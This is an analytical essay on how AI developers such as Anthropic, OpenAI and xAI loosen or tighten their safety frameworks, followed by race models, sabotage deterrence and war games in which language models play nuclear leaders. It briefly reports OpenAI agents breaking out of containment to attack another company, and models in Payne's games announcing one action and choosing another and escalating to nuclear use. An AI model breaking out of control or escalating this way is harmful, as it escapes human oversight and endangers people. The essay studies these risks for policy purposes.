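Developers sometimes rewrite the safety frameworks that their staff apply. Because these frameworks are public, anyone can compare two versions and see which promises a company has strengthened, weakened or dropped, but the reasons are harder to determine. A company may relax a rule because it learned from experience that the rule was badly designed, or because the rule had become inconvenient, and the new text can look much the same in either case.

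### Two theories of drift

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with seals its engineers knew could fail. The rubber seals, called O-rings, kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, and the design allowed for no damage to them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a seal could lose more material than that and still hold, so they classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with what the design allowed. The day before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They could not prove that cold made the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all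 seven astronauts died.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. They put each anomaly through the official review, and each one they accepted became the new baseline.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described organisations as working within limits of money, workload and safety. Managers notice every day when work costs too much, and staff notice when they have too much of it, so both keep looking for ways to save money or effort. Because nobody can see exactly where safe operation ends, these savings gradually move the work towards that limit, and an accident may be the first sign that someone has crossed it.

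If Vaughan's account applies to AI developers, they are likely to relax rules after small breaches that did no harm, while sincerely believing they are still keeping to the spirit of the policy. If Rasmussen's account applies, developers are likely to relax rules when competition or workload increases, with several companies doing so at about the same time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Anthropic had also promised to put safeguards in place whatever its rivals did. The new version turned them into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit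 to following them unilaterally".

An appendix still contains a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. The company would then wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead". It would also delay if it had strong evidence that all its competitors with such models had contained the risk and its own precautions were weaker.

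The new policy changes what Anthropic has to know before it must stop. Under the old policy, it had to pause unless its own safeguards were adequate, which it could investigate with its own models and staff. The new promise depends on evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which those companies keep secret. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. The promise will therefore bind it less often when it knows less about its competitors.

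Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. They passed most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

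Ambiguous test results are a weak reason to drop a commitment to pause. Developers can activate safeguards as a precaution when results are ambiguous, and Anthropic reports that doing so worked without undue burden. Anthropic objects that ambiguous results don't persuade other developers and governments to act. The case for dropping the commitment therefore depends mostly on what one company can achieve alone and what its rivals would do during a pause.

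Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. The old promise was less absolute than they had assumed. Anthropic said in the May 2025 version that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked equivalent ones (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). But the company had advertised the policy as a "first-of-its-kind public commitment", so outsiders had some reason to take it as firm.

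Anthropic has since partly reversed this change with two additions, neither of which obliges it to pause. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover.

### Smaller revisions

Vaughan's account fits some of Anthropic's less conspicuous changes. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days past a three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance, then extended the interval to six months.

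Anthropic's reason was still sensible, because rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities. The same version was also stricter in one respect, because it required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, rather than rely, as before, on tests specified in advance.

The timing of another revision looks worse. On 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its level 3 safeguards, it amended a footnote to the security standard for that level. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic called the revision minor and published the text with the changes marked. Few companies could stop such an employee,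 but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic first had to meet it.

In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. By July 2026, it promised them to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. The company relies on staff who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. Over the same months, it strengthened a different check by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

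### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025, it decided that it could release "High" models with adequate safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit also took safeguards into account.

The new clause about rivals was a larger departure. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" model if a rival had already released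 a similar one.

These conditions are stricter than critics of the clause sometimes acknowledge, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. It does not appear to have used the clause. When it released Astra at the Critical level in September 2026, it relied on the strength of its own safeguards.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the revision as bringing a sharper focus and "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. To sharpen the focus, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracked, arguing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it could deal with political misuse through its terms of service. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced, since the old framework had a Critical level for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote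 its Preparedness Framework*, complained that security principles such as multi-factor authentication gave too little information about how secure the company was. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI also dropped an earlier plan for a team to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed.

### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face attack

After the Hugging Face attack and its first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again, this time to make it stricter. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its new safety measures were not solely a response to the attack, because its models were also approaching or crossing thresholds it had mostly written in 2023.

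OpenAI changed its practice before it changed its written safety policy. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, even though it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing they need. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

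In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had cut its training systems off from the internet and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, so it is unclear which ones the group will see.

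No new edition of the framework seems to have appeared by the end of November, so OpenAI can still make these practices firm rules or leave itself room to relax them.

### What a score can say about conduct

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores on each criterion run from 0 per cent for a practice the company never mentions to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. A company that writes that it "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes that it will take it. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the results for consistency.

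Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 51, nearly triple the median, so the immaturity of the field cannot fully explain the low scores.

Small differences in score mean little, because the study's table of governance scores and its later discussion differ by up to four points for the same company, more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The ranking also depends on what the assessors count. Meta scored one point above Google DeepMind for its written policy, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third, but this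 is still a reason for caution about that result.

The scores measure what companies have promised, not whether a threshold is in the right place or whether anyone will respect it. xAI committed to publishing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also do more than its policy requires, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which still included the promise to pause. The score would not have predicted that Anthropic would drop that promise within a year.

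A detailed policy is still useful because it lets people notice a breach. Nobody could have said that Anthropic's tests were three days late if the company had promised only to test "regularly". But enforcement could discourage such detail. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, and the simplest way to avoid violations is to promise less. A law that also set minimum contents for frameworks would reduce that temptation.

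Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, mostly making them vaguer. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded them on cybersecurity tests. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of doubling the pace of AI research with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond that of competitors' models. But it also extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation. Neither company gave clear reasons for weakening its commitments.

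### Telling drift from learning

Four questions help to separate a company that is learning from one whose standards are slipping.

The timing of a change matters because a company has an obvious motive to change a rule that is about to stop a product. If it revises the rule while no model is near the threshold, it doesn't yet know how much it will gain. The company should also cite new evidence for the change, and evidence that a danger is smaller than feared is a better reason to relax a rule than evidence that the precaution is expensive. Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports the new text. Honest corrections should tighten some rules as well as loosen others, since a company's first guesses are unlikely to have all been too strict.

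| Change | Did it come before the old rule would have bound? | New evidence cited | Outside review of the change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer test interval, October 2024 | No, after a missed deadline | Experience of rushed tests | None known | Looser, with a stricter standard of proof |
| OpenAI's rival clause, April 2025 | Yes | None about the danger | None known | Looser, with conditions |
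| Anthropic's insider footnote, May 2025 | By about a week | None in its public summary | None known | Looser |
| xAI's removal of thresholds, August 2025 | No, Grok 4 had exceeded them | None | None known | Looser |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | By months | Ambiguous tests, limits of one company | None required | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| OpenAI's new practices, from August 2026 | No, the Critical rule already applied | The attack and Astra's test results | None known | Stricter |
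| Anthropic's new steps, autumn 2026 | Partly after it met a threshold | Rapid progress in AI | None known | Stricter |

xAI's revision does worst. The thresholds came from a draft, so the company had not broken a final promise, but it dropped them after a model had passed them and did not explain why. Anthropic announced version 3.0 openly and argued for it, so it is a reversal and not drift, but its timing is not entirely reassuring. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Two weeks earlier it had acknowledged that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an AI research threshold. In November it announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company probably did not know in February when that would happen, but it could see that stricter requirements were coming.

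Counting how many commitments a company strengthened and how many it weakened can also make the company look better than it should. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic gave up an obligation to stop and took on obligations to publish risk reports and safety goals. Publishing is useful, but it costs a company far less than halting a model. A fair comparison would also weigh how much each change could cost.

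The outside reviews that did take place looked at things other than the safety policies themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test Astra before its release. Such testing assesses the model rather than the rule that the company applies to it. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy after consulting the Trust, so people outside management have a say, but they are all part of the company's own structure.

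The tightening of late 2026 is the change most clearly justified by new evidence about the danger, since OpenAI had learned that its agents could break out and attack another company. But tightening rules after an accident is easier than keeping them tight, and Betts would expect the new procedures to weaken within a few years. Rasmussen would expect a company to trim monitoring that adds a fifth to its computing bill once the memory of the attack fades.

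Anthropic has not yet written most of its new steps into its policy. In October it planned to produce a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that in November the company delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps "over time". Until he does, the company could shorten the wait, for example to ten days, without publishing a revised policy.

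Overall, the record fits Rasmussen's account better than Vaughan's. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each gave competitors a larger role in their frameworks between April 2025 and February 2026, and Anthropic named competition as a reason. Vaughan's process is easier to see in details such as the test interval. It may be more common inside the companies, where people decide what counts as a minor anomaly and outsiders see no marked-up record of the changes.

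### The case for loosening

The best defence of these changes is that a developer pausing alone may make everyone less safe. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

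An invented example shows when this is right. Suppose four developers are working on powerful models. The most careful has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other three have a 1 per cent chance each, for a total of about 3.5 per cent. If the careful one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3 per cent. But suppose the pause makes the others more reckless, or deprives them of safety research they would have used, and their risks rise to 1.2 per cent each. The total is then 3.6 per cent, which is higher than without the pause. In this example, pausing increases the total risk if each rival's risk rises by more than about 0.17 percentage points.

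The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion, because a pause avoids less loss if someone else will cause the same harm anyway. A policy that ignored rivals completely could require a company to sacrifice a lot without improving safety.

However, the argument is weakest in the cases where the old rule would have required a pause. Anthropic had promised to pause only if it could not put adequate safeguards on its own model, and in that case its own share of the risk would be large. If the careful developer's chance of causing a catastrophe were 1 per cent, like the others', each rival's risk would have to rise by a third before the pause did harm. The argument also depends on the company being more careful than its rivals. Any developer can believe this about itself, and if all of them loosen their rules for this reason, each can use the others' lower standards to justify lowering its own.

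There is little evidence on how rivals respond to a pause. The delays of 2026 lasted weeks, so they don't show what would happen if a leading company stopped for a year. OpenAI did report that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Its response differed from the one in its 2025 clause. On 30 November it proposed common limits on how capable models may become before developers can show that they can reliably monitor them, so that a cautious company would not fall behind. Such limits would remove most of the case for loosening safety commitments, if each developer could check that the others were complying.

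## Models and war games: states that cannot see each other's AI programmes

The argument against pausing unilaterally depends on how close the rivals are. Governments also try to judge this about each other, but they know less than companies do because foreign AI programmes are partly secret. They rely on rough estimates of how far behind a rival is. Researchers have used mathematical models and war games to explore what states might do when these estimates are poor.

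### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July Britain's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. In November Amodei wrote that China was usually six to twelve months behind.

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but Epoch AI's figure doesn't cover models that Chinese companies keep to themselves. The institute's figure covers one kind of task. Amodei gave an overall judgement, and he had an interest in the answer because he was defending a slowdown, which makes more sense with a large lead. If every American developer delayed its work by six weeks, as Anthropic did, the delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead or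 a ninth of a twelve-month one.

Public tests also miss unreleased models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competition between AI firms, allows for this by assuming that rivals can observe a new capability only some time after its developer has it. Anthropic's staff, for example, began using Mythos Preview in February, three and a half months before the public could use a model of its class. That delay is nearly as long as the whole lag that Epoch AI reported. The true American lead could be almost twice what the tests show if Chinese companies release their models sooner, or much smaller if they hold models back for longer.

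Judgements about China's progress have already influenced what the United States lets it buy. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits, by requiring a licence. In July it promised to grant licences, and in December President Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Commerce Secretary Lutnick defended the July decision by saying that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Supporters of the sales also argued that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei were close enough behind to take the market if Nvidia left it.

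An agreed figure for the lag wouldn't have settled the dispute, because both sides could cite it in support of their position. If China is only four months behind, the chips may make little difference because it has nearly caught up, or they may be all it still lacks. To apply the threshold rule, officials would need to know how much the chips add to what China can make or smuggle anyway, and none of the published estimates of the lag measures that.

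### A race in which knowledge does harm

An early model of an AI race suggests that better estimates can make everyone less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

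Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. They consider three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own capability; or every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

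If two teams know nothing, with e at 1 and µ at 2, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts safety from 100 to 99 per cent raises its chance by half a percentage point, but it also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to reduce safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice here is to set safety at half that capability. A strong team can take more precautions, while a weak one takes risks in the hope that the other is weaker still.

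If both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between them. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its safety below the leader's by slightly more than the gap. With enmity at 1, the second team gets nothing if it loses, so it will make this cut whenever that leaves it with any safety at all. The leader can avoid being overtaken only by reducing its own safety to the size of the gap. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

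| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public knowledge removes the danger when one team is far ahead and makes it extreme when the teams are close. In this example, public knowledge does more harm than good on average, because in three-quarters of all pairs the teams are close enough for the leader to give up some safety.

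The ranking changes if the teams dislike each other less. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the same formulas give a 56 per cent chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when everything is public. Armstrong and colleagues first claim that danger increases the more the teams know, but they acknowledge this exception later.

Total ignorance, including of one's own capability, remains the safest condition, but it is hardly possible now that developers constantly test their models. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could still argue that researchers were in effect ignorant of their own capability because they didn't know how hard AI would be to build.

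*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. The states are more inclined to race when both are confident that superintelligence is possible. Moderate doubt makes a pause rational in a wider range of conditions, because neither can be sure of gaining anything by racing. If that is right, each impressive demonstration of progress makes an agreement to pause a little harder to reach.

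### When openness makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. They add a measure of decisiveness, m, which determines how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. That chance is e^(mk) divided by the sum of e^(mk) for both states, where k is each state's capability minus its safety and e is about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 in k gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and more than 99 per cent when m is 50.

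When the model includes luck, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with strong enmity in which private information becomes safer once m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches 6. Two states that discover they are level have little reason to cut corners if luck will largely decide the winner, but a state that discovers it is far behind still has a reason to stop competing.

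The model also allows for the losing state to run dangerous tests before the race ends. This makes both states less careful, because each controls only part of the total risk and its own precautions do less to keep it safe.

Nobody can measure m for AI, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to reveal its capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will believe a race is decisive when they feel sure how to reach the goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed and the United States was spending heavily on building a bomb. By the same reasoning, AI developers that can predict how much a larger training run will improve a model are in a more decisive race than those that can only guess, and openness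 between them is more dangerous.

The paper's historical cases are less tidy than its model. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles like sausages. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a race with private information, in which a state that thinks it is behind takes risks.

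But the Americans had an estimate of Soviet capability, and it was badly wrong. In both models a state either knows a capability correctly or knows only the range it falls in, so neither model can show what happens when a government acts confidently on a false figure. A state that overestimates its rival might needlessly race as hard as one that has correctly discovered a close competitor.

A lagging state's behaviour also depends on its relations with the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states with a risky technology, the lagging state waits until it catches up before using the technology if the two states are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people may be less patient than the model's states.

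### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears losing an AI race could also try to sabotage its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains the major powers. They reason that a state close to superintelligence endangers every other state, because it could either dominate them or lose control of its AI. Its rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has little reason to try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

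Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the forms of sabotage on a ladder of increasing severity. The lowest rung is espionage on developers' messages, devices and buildings. The second is covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and the fourth is physical attacks on the same targets. The highest is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

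They doubt that any state could protect itself. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction, and spies and hackers would remain a threat afterwards.

The threat of sabotage can deter only if each side can find its rival's large AI projects, distinguish an attempt at dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, and judge how close the attempt is to success. The rival must also know in advance that such an attempt would lead to sabotage, and must recognise the sabotage as a limited response and not the start of a war.

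AI makes most of this harder than nuclear missiles did. A satellite can photograph a silo, but a data centre looks the same from above whether it is serving customers or training a new model. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that improve AI with little human help, and this kind of work is especially hard to see. Even with access inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have worse access.

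It is also unclear where the red line is. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes" its project is an unacceptable risk, so a mistaken belief is enough. Under the threshold rule, a government that thinks its survival is at stake will attack on weak evidence.

If attempts at dominance are rare, most of the projects that spies flag could be harmless, as most flagged models were in the earlier safety-test example. A false alarm would mean an attack on another state, rather than the needless restriction it meant in that example.

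Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an attacker can pass off covert sabotage as an ordinary fault because training runs are so unpredictable. This protects the attacker, but a state that doesn't know it has been attacked won't be deterred. A government that expects sabotage may also blame a rival for a training run that failed by accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this. They want states to agree in advance what each step on the ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for something worse. They also want states to build large data centres away from cities, in case a state misjudges an attack anyway. They think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually inspect a facility's code and report only whether it was creating dangerous new models, so the owner could keep its secrets. States could also add a joint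 off-switch.

These measures would reduce the number of mistaken attacks, but several of them don't exist yet. Hendrycks and colleagues count defining thresholds and watching rivals' projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean solution. They also reject a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI partly because nobody could verify it, yet sabotage depends on much of the same information. They would answer that espionage can supply it without a rival's consent, and that a state facing sabotage has a stronger reason to admit inspectors than one that has only signed a treaty. That is plausible for a huge construction project, but less convincing for a software improvement that a few dozen people know about.

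### Language models as nuclear leaders

Mathematical models describe states that calculate perfectly. Researchers use simulations to study how players behave in a confusing, fast-moving crisis, and the players are increasingly language models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 crisis games, totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

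Payne deliberately gave the players poor information. One side was told that the opposing leader was erratic and that its own information had significant gaps. A nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was accidental.

The sides used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games and threatened a strategic strike in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

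All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum, although Payne describes these as the model's own choices in some footnotes. In one of the two, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a final warning, which the accident rule turned into full-scale war. Gemini had therefore judged GPT-5.2's intention fairly well, though Payne uses the case as one of his main examples and treats it as a failure to act on a danger Gemini had seen.

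Claude made a clearer mistake in another game. It was well ahead on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure how much of the change came from the deadline.

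The rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, enough territory won the game, and no victory condition counted casualties. A player that never made concessions may simply have been following a winning strategy.

### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the models with single questions instead of long games. The study came from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about acquiring nuclear weapons, stopping others from acquiring them, and arms control. Changing which country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

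The models looked far more restrained than Payne's players, choosing to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers to the escalation questions. With threats of nuclear force included, the figure ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model.

Part of the difference from Payne's result comes from the number of choices in each game. His games averaged nearly 16 turns, and both players made a choice on each turn. Even if each choice had only a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. That is half of Payne's figure, so the remaining difference must come from the scenarios, the models and the rules, including how one side's escalation provokes the other's.

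The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did so on 42 per cent. An official who asked a model such a question only once could not know whether asking again would produce different advice.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The added sentences changed each model's rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because some countries' actual doctrines threaten early nuclear use.

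Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time to propose conditional cooperation. Payne's game had no such option, which is another reason to be careful with his finding that models never compromise.

### Comparing models with people

Neither study compares the models with human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, does so in a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and could not take proper account of what kind of people they were dealing with. Jensen and colleagues report more cautiously that the models can be more aggressive and that their answers change with the scenario.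 The models in *Human vs. Machine* are now at least two years out of date, so the comparison needs to be repeated before the result is applied to current systems.

In the tabletop war game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from 43 games played over four years. One of the most common moves was stealing a rival's model weights or algorithmic secrets. Players who relied on public information tended to have a limited or mistaken view of what was happening. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong incentives to compete.

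The thefts matter to both kinds of theory. A state that steals a model closes the gap without any visible progress, so an estimate of its lag can become wrong overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues class the theft of weights as covert sabotage, the second step of the ladder, so players were routinely taking that step. If real governments do the same, a state that discovers a theft can't easily tell whether its rival wants to catch up or is preparing to stop it.

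The people who ran the games drew these lessons from patterns they noticed. They also designed the rules, and players will steal often in a game that makes theft easy and effective.

### What role-play can show about real leaders

Simulations are useful for showing what can happen. If players keep mistaking an accident for an attack, the signals between them are inadequate, and planners can improve those signals without knowing how often real leaders would make the same mistake. Simulations can also show the effect of changing a single feature. Jensen and colleagues changed only the country named in the prompt, so they could attribute a difference in the answers to that change.

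Researchers cannot check simulated escalation rates against the behaviour of real leaders, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers and no state is known to have bombed another's AI data centre to win a race. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also raises the possibility that leaders have been lucky, and that their restraint would fail under enough pressure. His games don't show which explanation is right.

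Human players share some of the models' limitations. They know that nobody will die and that the game ends that afternoon, and a student or an analyst playing a president has never had to answer to voters or generals. But they can draw on experience of how institutions work. A leader in Payne's game makes each decision alone, while a real leader has to persuade colleagues, and subordinates may delay or misunderstand orders.

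Language models are also trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy, so a model that reasons about credibility and resolve may be repeating the theory that researchers hope to test. Payne acknowledges this risk but points out that the three models behaved very differently in identical situations. This is good evidence that the training texts did not determine the outcome, but it doesn't show that any of the models behaves like a head of government.

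The simulations are much better evidence about the models themselves, which matters if governments use them for advice. A ministry could test the system it plans to use by asking each question many times, with and without a deadline, and comparing the answers with those of its own experts. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers to their scenarios as a baseline. Until someone does, it is unclear whether a model that recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers is more or less aggressive than the officials it advises.

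## Experiments and forecasting records: what improves judgement

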